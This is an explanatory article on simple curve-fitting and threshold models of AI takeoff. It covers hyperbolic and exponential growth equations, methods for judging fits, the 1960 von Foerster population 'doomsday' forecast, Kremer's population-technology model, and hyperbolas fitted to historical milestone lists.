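# Single-threshold and universal-law models of AI takeoff and capability jumps

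## What it means to fit one curve or one threshold to AI progress

Single-threshold and universal-law models are simple mathematical descriptions of how artificial intelligence might speed up. A forecaster takes a measure of progress, such as a benchmark score or the pace of research, and either fits one curve to its past values or names one critical value beyond which progress should behave differently. The resulting forecast may be a date, a growth rate or a warning of runaway growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", and that a great many very good ones would follow soon after.

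*Takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or in which AI progress speeds up sharply. Writers measure its speed differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with a slow one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, used economic growth. He called takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied a general version of this test to estimates of past world output. He found only two apparent cases of anything faster than slow, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, where the records are sparse. Tom Davidson, in a 2023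 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

A *capability jump* is a gain in measured ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date or scale. A gain can be a jump for its date but not for its scale. If a laboratory gives its next model far more computing power than usual, the model may score well above the trend by date and exactly on the trend by computing power. Shah and colleagues, in their paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety, assume that general abilities will not jump relative to inputs (computing power, data, research effort). They allow that AI doing AI research could increase the inputs so quickly that progress jumps relative to calendar time.

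In a *threshold model*, behaviour changes in kind once one quantity passes a critical value. The standard example is a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission sets off, on average, slightly fewer than one further fission, and grows if it sets off slightly more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for fast takeoff, remarked in a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano that an almost critical pile existed an hour before the first critical one in Chicago. A *universal law* is a claim that one mathematical form describes progress across different systems, eras or measures.

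### The curves and the equation behind them

Most published fits use one of seven shapes. In the formulas below, A is the measured quantity, t is time, and the other letters are parameters, constants that the forecaster adjusts to fit the curve to the data.

| Shape | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Adds the same amount every year |
| Exponential | a·e^(ct) | Grows at a constant percentage rate; every doubling takes equally long |
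| Logistic | K/(1 + B·e^(−ct)) | Starts nearly exponential, is steepest at K/2, levels off at the ceiling K |
| Hyperbolic | C/(t* − t)^q | Doublings get shorter; the formula goes to infinity at t* |
| Double exponential | a^(e^(ct)), with a above 1 | The logarithm of A grows exponentially; doublings get shorter, with no end date |
| Step | a before date T, a + h after | One jump, flat on either side |
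| Broken line | a + bt before T, a + bT + d(t − T) after | The slope changes at the breakpoint T; some versions let the level jump too |

Several of these curves come from one equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of AI capability. The equation makes the speed at which A grows depend on the level A has already reached, which is how modellers represent a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. The exponent p determines the shape of the curve, and the constant k scales how fast A grows.

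Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.5 that factor is about 1.4, and A grows as the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. At p = 1 the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. At p = 2 the factor is one half. If A then starts at 1 and k = 0.1, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 units. This is a finite-time singularity. It occurs for every p above 1, because doubling times that shrink by a fixed factor have a finite sum. The solution is then the hyperbola in the table, with q = 1/(p − 1).

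So p = 1 is itself a threshold, and a small error in p puts a forecast on the wrong side of it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He reads t* as physicists often read singularities in their models, as a date before which some process missing from the equation must take over. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that elsewhere in this debate means the returns to software research, a different number.)

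Ord also shows how much the prediction of a singularity depends on modelling growth as a power of A. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), the time A needs to reach infinity is the area under the curve 1/f(A) from today's level upwards, and a singularity exists only if that area is finite. If f(A) = A log A, the area is infinite and growth is doubly exponential. This is superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A stays finite at every date. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²) and never reaches infinity, though the first few months could easily be mistaken for the start of a hyperbola. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on f at every higher level of A, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm one or rule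 it out unless the forecaster assumes the form of f.

### Three curves through the same points

We may learn little from a short series. For example, an exponential and a logistic with a ceiling of 5 can both match the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10), the p = 2 case just described, at t = 0 and t = 4.

| t | Hyperbola | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
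| 2 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Up to t = 4, the curves never differ by more than about 5%. At t = 9, the hyperbola is more than three times the exponential. At t = 10, the hyperbola is infinite, while the logistic has reached 2.9.

The growth rates do differ early on. Between t = 0 and t = 4, the hyperbola's rate climbs from 10% to 17% per unit of time, the exponential's stays near 13%, and the logistic's falls from 14% to 12%. But a forecaster must estimate these rates from the gaps between neighbouring readings, and a 5% error in each reading is enough to hide a difference of a few percentage points.

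### Judging a fit

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the points used to fit it. It is the easiest measure to report and to improve, because extra parameters always help. A quartic (a polynomial with five parameters) passes exactly through all five of the hyperbola's readings from t = 0 to 4, but gives 5 at t = 9, half the correct value. If the last reading is 5% too high, the quartic still fits perfectly, but its value at t = 9 rises to 15.5, while the two-parameter exponential's value rises only from 3.2 to 3.5. The quartic is overfitting, which means it fits the error as well as the trend.

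Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, illustrate the limits of in-sample scores. They use time horizons from the testing organisation METR, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. On 15 leading models, their logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they caution that the two curves are not directly comparable. METR's curve minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so mistaking two minutes for four counts as much as mistaking two hours for four. The logistic minimises errors in the raw horizon, so the few longest horizons almost entirely determine its fit. Comparing the curves by raw error therefore favours the logistic, which also has three parameters to the exponential's two.

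A standard way to compare models with different numbers of parameters is to add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit (minus twice the log-likelihood) and choose the model with the lowest total. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is 2.7 for 15 points. With that many points, and errors that are independent and normally distributed, an extra parameter improves the BIC only if it cuts the squared error by more than about 17%. The blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* uses BIC because a broken line has more parameters than a straight one, and so tends to fit the data better whether or not the trend really changed. The post then repeats the comparison a few thousand times, each time with a random fifth of the points removed, to see how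 often the broken line is still preferred. Neither criterion adds a penalty for the shapes, start dates and measures that a forecaster tried and dropped before publishing.

Cross-validation tests prediction directly by fitting a curve to some of the data and scoring it on the data held back. When the aim is a forecast, the held-back data should come from later dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses an expanding window. It fits each curve to the early AI models, predicts the later ones, then adds one more model to the fit and repeats. The main score, chosen in advance, is the error within six months of the cutoff.

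How much this helps depends on which curves are being compared. In the worked example, the hyperbola is at 2.50 by t = 6, well above the exponential at 2.15 and the logistic at 2.07. The exponential and the logistic still differ by only 4%, although the exponential will grow without limit and the logistic will level off at 5.

That last difficulty is identifiability, meaning whether the data can determine a parameter or whether widely different values fit equally well. Raising the logistic's ceiling from 5 to 50 while keeping the same endpoints shifts the values in between by about 1%, too little for five noisy readings to distinguish the two ceilings. The hyperbola's end date looks better determined, but if the curve must still pass through both endpoints, an error of 5% in the last reading, up or down, moves the date anywhere from 9.3 to 10.9. The curve's value at t = 9 then lies anywhere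 between 6 and 28.

### The choice of scale

The shape of a progress curve also depends on the axis. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals curves upwards on a linear axis and is a straight line on a logarithmic one. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares METR's steep curve with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks and has risen more nearly in a straight line. It concludes that the two show essentially the same trend on different axes. Treating minutes as a direct measure of ability gives odd results. METR's figures give Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more ability than the whole earlier history of AI.

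Ord points out the same ambiguity in chess. Programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo points (the standard chess rating) each year, so their progress looks linear. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning. On that measure, the same progress is exponential.

Any steadily rising series can take on any other rising shape, given a suitable change of scale. Suppose the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10) gives the average number of tasks a system attempts per failure. Its success rate is then t/10, a straight line that reaches 100% at t = 10, when the hyperbola goes to infinity. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics, and notes that METR's time horizon somewhat resembles such a measure, because it could become infinite even if the system were perfect at only one narrow kind of task. Some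 features can survive a change of scale. For example, if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But growth can be superexponential on one scale and not on another, so a claim that progress is "faster than exponential" needs an argument for the scale as well as for the fit.

### Mechanism and universality

When several curves fit the data, we can sometimes choose between them by finding a mechanism, a causal account of why a quantity grows as it does that others can test separately from the fit. Ord retells an example from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of the pace of AI. In it, computing speeds double every two years, and AI systems take over the work of keeping that up. After the next doubling, these digital researchers run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes a year, the one after that takes half a year, and the series ends in a singularity after four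 years. This is the p = 2 pattern again, but here it follows from premises that can each be checked. Some of them hold up poorly. Ord observes that the doublings have needed ever more labour and capital, and that new generations of chips take time to produce however fast the designers think.

A hyperbola chosen only because it fits the data has no theory behind it for a critic to examine, though it can still be useful as description. Epoch AI, for example, includes a quadratic among its candidate curves, which can capture acceleration without explaining its cause. Forecasters go wrong when they extend such a curve far beyond the data as though a theory supported it.

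Talk of universal laws borrows from physics, where universality has an exact meaning. As water is heated under pressure towards its critical point, at 374 °C, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero. Close to the critical temperature Tc, the difference is proportional to (Tc − T)^β, with β about 0.33. The magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks with the same exponent as they approach their own critical temperature, although they have almost nothing in common with water at the atomic level. The renormalisation group, a theory Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s, explains the agreement. Near the critical point, fluctuations extend over distances so much larger than an atom that atomic detail stops mattering, and only a few features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, determine the exponents. Physicists have also used the theory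 to predict which materials should have different exponents, and have tested those predictions.

A likeness between a curve of AI progress and a curve of, say, population growth has no comparable support as evidence of a shared cause. Savings accounts and bacteria both grow exponentially, but for different reasons. Curves with quite different futures can also look alike over a short range, as the worked example shows. In physics, universality covers the exponents but not the critical temperature, which differs from one material to the next. So even if AI progress followed a true universal law of this type, forecasters would still have to find the threshold separately for each system before they could predict a date.

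### From apes to humans

The best-known threshold claim about intelligence rests on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees rather than on a curve. The two lineages split a few million years ago. The human brain is three to four times larger but has much the same design, yet only humans have built nuclear plants and spacecraft. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He infers that a small improvement in design can open up many abilities at once. If so, AI might pass a similar point with as little warning.

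Christiano had answered this in 2018, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them far better at all of these, but evolution could go a very long time without making such changes. Traits that natural selection favors change smoothly, while other traits can change suddenly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so it should increase more smoothly.

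Yudkowsky answers that Christiano's reply explains why human abilities came late but not why they are so broad. He argues that humans gained abilities in so many new domains with so few genes that designs of this sort must exist, whatever the search that finds them is optimizing for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims. It gives a probability of roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. It gives roughly 30% to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, partly because researchers set only the broad aims while the training process fills in the details, which leaves room for oversights like evolution's.

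The same essay offers a possible mechanism, which the ape argument otherwise lacks. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of transmission lasts about ten links on average; at 95% it lasts about twenty. A small improvement in copying therefore doubles how long a skill lasts, and the effect grows as accuracy approaches 100%. In this way a gradual change in brains could produce a sudden growth in culture, and experimenters can study the mechanism in people and animals. Whether AI development has an equivalent of copying accuracy is a separate question, and *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

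All of this rests on one event. A critical brain size, a late shift in what selection favoured and a slow build-up of culture would each have left much the same record, but they imply different futures for AI. We also can't tell from that record where a comparable threshold would lie on any scale of computing power or benchmark scores. Christiano did not treat his reply as settling the question either. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

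## The 1960 forecast of infinite world population in November 2026

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, got the date by fitting a hyperbola to 24 population estimates, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. To avoid counting any figure twice, they left out estimates that seemed only to repeat others. Heinz von Foerster worked on cybernetics at the University of Illinois, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

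Their equation starts from ordinary growth, in which a population N gains aN people a year, and makes the rate a depend on N. Biologists usually let a fall as crowding increases, which gives the logistic curve and fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans may differ because they communicate, so that a larger population can form a more effective coalition against nature. They therefore let a rise in proportion to N^(1/q), and the solution is

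N = K/(t* − t)^q.

The best fit had q = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. Because q is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the p = 2 hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error is too wide to support a specific day. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

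To show that the date was stable, von Foerster and colleagues reported how closely earlier rulers could have forecast it from the population figures of their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They allowed an error of ten years for their own forecast. The errors shrink in years, but less time remained for each later forecast. As a share of that time, the error was about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and for von Foerster and colleagues. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved something similar for a feedback model in which improvements arrive at random. Even an observer who knows every parameter of the model becomes no more certain, relative to the time remaining, as the singularity approaches.

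The forecast also extrapolated far beyond the data, because the fitted curve doubles fewer than five times between the first population estimate and the last, in 1958, but infinitely many times between 1958 and 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues described the forecast as extending only 4% beyond their last data point, which is true if the distance is measured in calendar years.

### The curve against the count

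| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years and, if anything, was too low. Nautilus quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the hyperbola beat conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Actual population fell below the forecast curve in the mid-1990s. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* dates this to around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still above the curve in 1994.

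The growth rate had begun to fall three decades earlier, after peaking at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK. The curve required it to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Because population had started out growing faster than the curve required, the total stayed close to the forecast long after the rate began to fall. A forecaster who checked only the total would have seen no problem until the 1990s.

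About 8.3 billion people were alive in November 2026. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a growth rate of 0.83% for the year, from United Nations projections. Even with the end date moved to 2032, the late end of the forecast's error range, and the other values unchanged, the curve gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. Women had over five children on average in the 1960s and now have about 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). In the UN's medium scenario, population peaks at just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

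### More people, more ideas

The coalitions of the 1960 paper were only a sketch of a mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a fuller one by combining two older ideas. Any number of people can use an invention without using it up, so a larger population, which has more inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. And in a world like the one Thomas Malthus described, population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, so technology determines how many people can live. In the simplest version, with T for the level of technology:

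- N = cT, because technology limits population;
- dT/dt = gNT, because each person adds the same percentage to technology each year;
- therefore dN/dt = gN², and N = 1/(g(t* − t)).

This is the 1960 hyperbola with q equal to 1. Kremer also tested the mechanism separately from the curve by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This supports the mechanism much better than a close fit does, because other explanations lead to the same curve. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), for example, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto derive the same hyperbola by making births proportional to the number of possible pairs of people, with no reference to ideas or technology. They add that their model has no singularity if time moves in discrete steps.

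The relation N = cT stopped holding because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Better technology, which had once increased population, now raised incomes. If population stops growing, N is constant and dT/dt = gNT describes exponential growth. The exponent p falls from 2 to 1, which removes the singularity. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this change to reconcile the accelerating growth of world output over ten thousand years with the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150.

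Dean Spears, an economic demographer interviewed by Popular Science, attributes the population boom to sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease, which let more children survive. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most survive, so the boom was a single large change that for a time looked like part of an accelerating series.

For nearly all of the two thousand years in the fit, extra output led to a larger population. The world totals therefore contained hardly any information about what would happen if it stopped doing so, and the error of ±0.009 on the exponent could not account for that possibility. There was evidence of such a change in several rich countries, where birth rates had been falling since the nineteenth century, and Spears says that population specialists in 1960 knew there was no reason to expect growth to stay so fast.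 Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals partly to reduce the influence of local fluctuations and migration, but this also hid the countries where extra output no longer led to faster population growth. Kremer, writing three decades later, claimed only that growth had been proportional to population "over most of history".

### World output and the quality of old figures

Output kept growing after birth rates fell, so economists could still try fitting a hyperbola to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a stochastic model to a GWP series going back to 10,000 BC or earlier. Random shocks push output up or down in the model, so the same starting level can lead to an explosion at different dates or to none at all. Roodman estimated that the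 underlying growth was faster than exponential. In the model, an explosion was practically certain from the 2019 level of output, with a median date of 2047. His revised paper, Roodman (2026), has the same median.

The revised paper reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model had the right spread, only about a fifth of them would. Either world output itself or the figures for it have been smoother than the model allows.

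Roodman's model fails more plainly on recent growth. In the 2020 paper, he lists the stable growth of recent decades among the developments that the model reproduces poorly, and suggests that a model with several variables might do better. Bellina and colleagues put the exponent q for world output at 2. By a rough calculation, a smooth hyperbola with that exponent and an end date of 2047 would already have been growing at 7% a year in 2019. The world economy was growing at about 3%, with no sign of speeding up. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. He notes that if the model also lets the economy use up natural resources, an explosion can turn into a collapse, and he concludes that the world economy tends toward instability in the long run.

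The economist Robin Hanson (2000) instead fitted the same long history with three modes of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each growing roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. This model implies steady growth in the industrial era. Hanson thought that a fourth mode might appear within a century and double output in a matter of days. But his model has no gradual run-up from which to predict the date, and two past transitions are very little evidence about the timing or speed of a third.

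The choice between a smooth hyperbola and a few changes of pace depends heavily on the early figures, most of which nobody measured. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, made this objection in a 2020 essay, arguing that the early population and output figures are largely guesses. The sources of the figures support him. Hanson took his output series from Brad DeLong's *Estimating world GDP* (1998). DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, who relied on a 1978 reference work by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years back to 10,000 BC. The economic historian Angus Maddison compiled the main alternative series, but according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), he also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Because these series share a source, their agreement is weak evidence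 that any of them is right.

Another problem with output is that part of any hyperbola fitted to the centuries before 1820 comes from an assumption used to estimate the data. DeLong had no measurements of world income per person for that period, so in one version he estimated it from population growth, assuming a constant relation between the two. If population growth was itself proportional to population, estimated income per person rises with population, and estimated output accelerates even more than population does.

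The population figures differ too, by much more than the 7% of the 1960 fit. For the year 1, von Foerster's curve gives about 95 million people, while the figures that DeLong took from Kremer give 170 million. For the year 1000, they give about 190 million and 265 million. Growth sped up enormously on any of these estimates. On DeLong's figures, the population took more than five centuries to double after the year 1000, while Popular Science says it reached four billion in 1974, less than fifty years after reaching two billion. But the figures are too uncertain to show whether the speed-up was smooth.

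### AI workers in place of children

Those who still expect explosive growth mostly accept that the link between output and population broke, but argue that AI could replace it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, wrote that slower population growth had in effect cancelled the singularity. He argued that the Industrial Revolution let machines make up for some of the missing workers, but economies became worse at turning growth into researchers. AI could change that by letting money buy researchers directly. Davidson makes the same argument using the economic term "accumulable", which describes an input whose stock rises as output rises. Labour was accumulable when more food meant more people, but stopped being so when richer families had fewer children. It would become accumulable again if AI systems could do the work.

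In Kremer's equations, N would now be the number of AI workers. If an economy spends a fixed share of its output on them, and output rises with technology, then N = cT holds again without any births, and growth is again hyperbolic.

The algebra is correct, but the result holds only if AI does nearly all of the work of research. Any essential part that only humans can do will grow no faster than the number of humans available to do it. The owners of AI systems also have to keep spending the extra output on more AI workers, which is a choice, as having children was. The simple version also assumes that each worker always adds the same percentage to technology. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, p falls to 1 or below even when the number of workers rises with output. How quickly ideas get harder to find also determines whether AI research on software alone could lead to explosive progress.

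Two thousand years of population figures can't settle any of this, because every researcher in that time was a person. Even if the loop does close again, the figures can't be used to predict a date. A child needs about twenty years to become a researcher and a program can be copied in perhaps minutes, so there is no reason to expect the constants from the human past to apply.

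## One singularity date drawn from many different series

People have also extended series other than population to an end date in the 2020s. Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of long-run social change, fitted hyperbolas to two lists of great events in the history of life and civilisation, and got end dates of 2029 and 2027. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he took the curves' resemblance to von Foerster's curve as a sign that simple mathematical regularities have governed evolution on Earth for billions of years.

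He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" through his books. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he argues that each new one builds on the last and climbs more steeply, so the series as a whole grows exponentially. He extends the law back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The historian Henry Adams had proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from the doubling of coal output. One of his calculations put the end date at 2025, and another at 1921.

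### From gaps to rates

One of Kurzweil's charts shows 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, taken from a list by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis's own version has 28 because it starts with the Big Bang. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next. Panov turned the gaps into a rate by dividing one year by the length of the gap. For example, Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to about 1775 and modern physics to 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 0.008 milestones a year. Korotayev then fitted a hyperbola to the rates on each list:

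- Modis's list: 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: 1.886/(2027 − t)

The curve for Modis's list gives a rate of 0.0081 for 1775, almost exactly the measured rate. Both fits have an R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of about 0.999. With a constant near 2, milestones arrive about once per thousand years when the end date is 2,000 years away and about once per century when it is 200 years away, so each milestone is roughly half as far from the end date as the one before.

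Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this hyperbolic pattern exponential and never calculated an end date from it. Those who did calculate one got quite different answers from the same two lists. One of them, Modis (2012) in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tried a version in which the change per milestone grows exponentially.

| List | Who fitted it | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
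| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Modis | Modis, exponential version | about 2022 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |

The dates vary so much because most of the milestones barely constrain them. Moving the end date by 30 years changes its distance from the invention of agriculture by only 0.3%, but its distance from the Industrial Revolution by 12%. Only the last four or five milestones help distinguish one date in this century from another, and a poorly chosen date barely lowers the R².

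Bellina and colleagues also made their curve pass exactly through the last measured rate, and they warn that the estimate depends strongly on where a series ends. On Modis's list, the last rate comes from the 45 years between the milestone for nuclear energy and DNA and the one for the Internet. If Modis had dated the Internet ten years earlier, their end date would have been about twenty years earlier. A dating error also shifts their result. They count the years on Modis's list back from 2020, but Modis counted from 2000, so their version puts the Internet in 2015. With the dates corrected, the same calculation gives 2038.

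### Milestones and memory

Modis collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, only twelve of which he counts as independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent events without dates, and Modis added the dates. Another timeline was a biology professor's class assignment, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. He then looked for clusters of events, using time intervals that get wider further into the past. As a result, the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles, some 200 million years apart, belong to one milestone, while modern physics and nuclear energy, 50 years apart, count as two. This grouping produces some of the convergence.

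Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests that the apparent convergence of historical events on one date may come entirely from how people remember the past. People and history books might give equal space to ever longer stretches of time, so that the last 80 years get as much as the 160 before them. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who lists Western book printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would have converged around 1540. Schmidhuber's own list converges on 2040, and he warns readers that he may be biased because he was born in 1963 and would like to see it happen.

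The choice of events alone can produce Korotayev's hyperbola. If a historian lists events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, each half as old as the one before, then an event x years ago is followed by the next one x/2 years later, so the rate is 2/x. This is Korotayev's formula, including the constant of about 2, and its end date is the day the historian wrote the list. The R² is also a weak test. Even if each gap were a random fraction of the event's age, between a quarter and three quarters, a fit on logarithmic axes would still have an R² above 0.99, because the ages range from years to billions of years.

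The pure memory account misses one detail. It predicts convergence on about 2000, when Modis and Panov compiled their lists, but Korotayev's dates are nearly thirty years later. Modis's list has fewer milestones near the end than the halving rule requires, with none between 1950 and 1995. Perhaps change had slowed, or perhaps historians hesitate to call something a milestone until enough time has passed to judge its importance.

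Korotayev responds to doubts about how the milestones were chosen by arguing that Modis and Panov worked independently. Modis was in Geneva and used Western sources, while Panov was in Moscow and 18 of his 30 references were Russian works. They had no source in common. The origin of life is the only milestone with about the same name and date on both lists, and Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, while Panov has seven. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists until he saw how closely the fitted curves agreed. He republished the analysis as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

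This rules out copying but not a shared habit of memory, since both men looked back from about 2000 with the scholarship of their time. Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about the historians Kurzweil relied on, who were all contemporary. If two authors disagree about which events mattered and still get the same curve, the curve may well depend more on how people choose events than on the events themselves. A better test would fit lists that historians compiled in, say, 1700 and 1850, to see whether they converge on the same date or each on the time it was compiled.

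Claims of independent agreement also tend to become exaggerated as people repeat them. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reports that Australian, Russian and American researchers had separately calculated a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev checked the claim and found that neither Graeme Snooks, the Australian, nor Kurzweil, the American, had calculated a singularity. Panov, the Russian, had calculated one, but his date was 2004.

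The population figures show that history has accelerated, but the lists add little independent evidence. Modis concedes that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern in his data.

### Modis's slowdown

Modis reads his list as evidence that change is about to slow. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He fits these values with the slope of a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially, peaks and then falls. In his fit, the peak came in the mid-1990s.

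The exponential version predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic version predicted none until 2033. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that the exponential's three milestones never appeared. This is an out-of-sample test, which is rare for forecasts of this kind, but Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. He mentions that an acquaintance told him Facebook should count.

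His own forecast then ran into the same difficulty. In the update, he suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a new list of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and dates AI to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast. He now forecasts the next cluster for around 2050.

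The new curve peaks at milestone 13.7, but Modis fitted it to only the first 13 milestones, so none of the points lies on the falling side. The main sign of a slowdown is two successive gaps of 46 years, but the next gap, from the Internet to AI, shrank again to 28 years. Modis acknowledges that his choice of milestones is subjective and describes the method as a rough guide. The assumption that all milestones are equally important is harder to defend, because nobody can measure importance separately from the gaps.

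### One shape from different processes

Even if the milestones do follow a hyperbola, they need not share a cause with population. Bellina and colleagues derive the two curves from different kinds of combination. Where their population model counts only pairs of people, their model of milestones allows combinations of any size, on the idea that new things come from recombining old ones:

- With M milestones so far, a combination of i of them has weight α^i, where α is between 0 and 1, so larger combinations succeed less often.
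- Adding up combinations of every size gives a rate of new milestones proportional to about (1 + α)^M.
- Each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α, which is 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's.
- A rate that rises by a fixed factor with every event follows a hyperbola, C/(t* − t).

The number of people follows a hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate at which they occur does. The total number of milestones grows logarithmically and reaches only 27 after ten billion years. Bellina and colleagues say earlier authors were mistaken to treat the two as one process.

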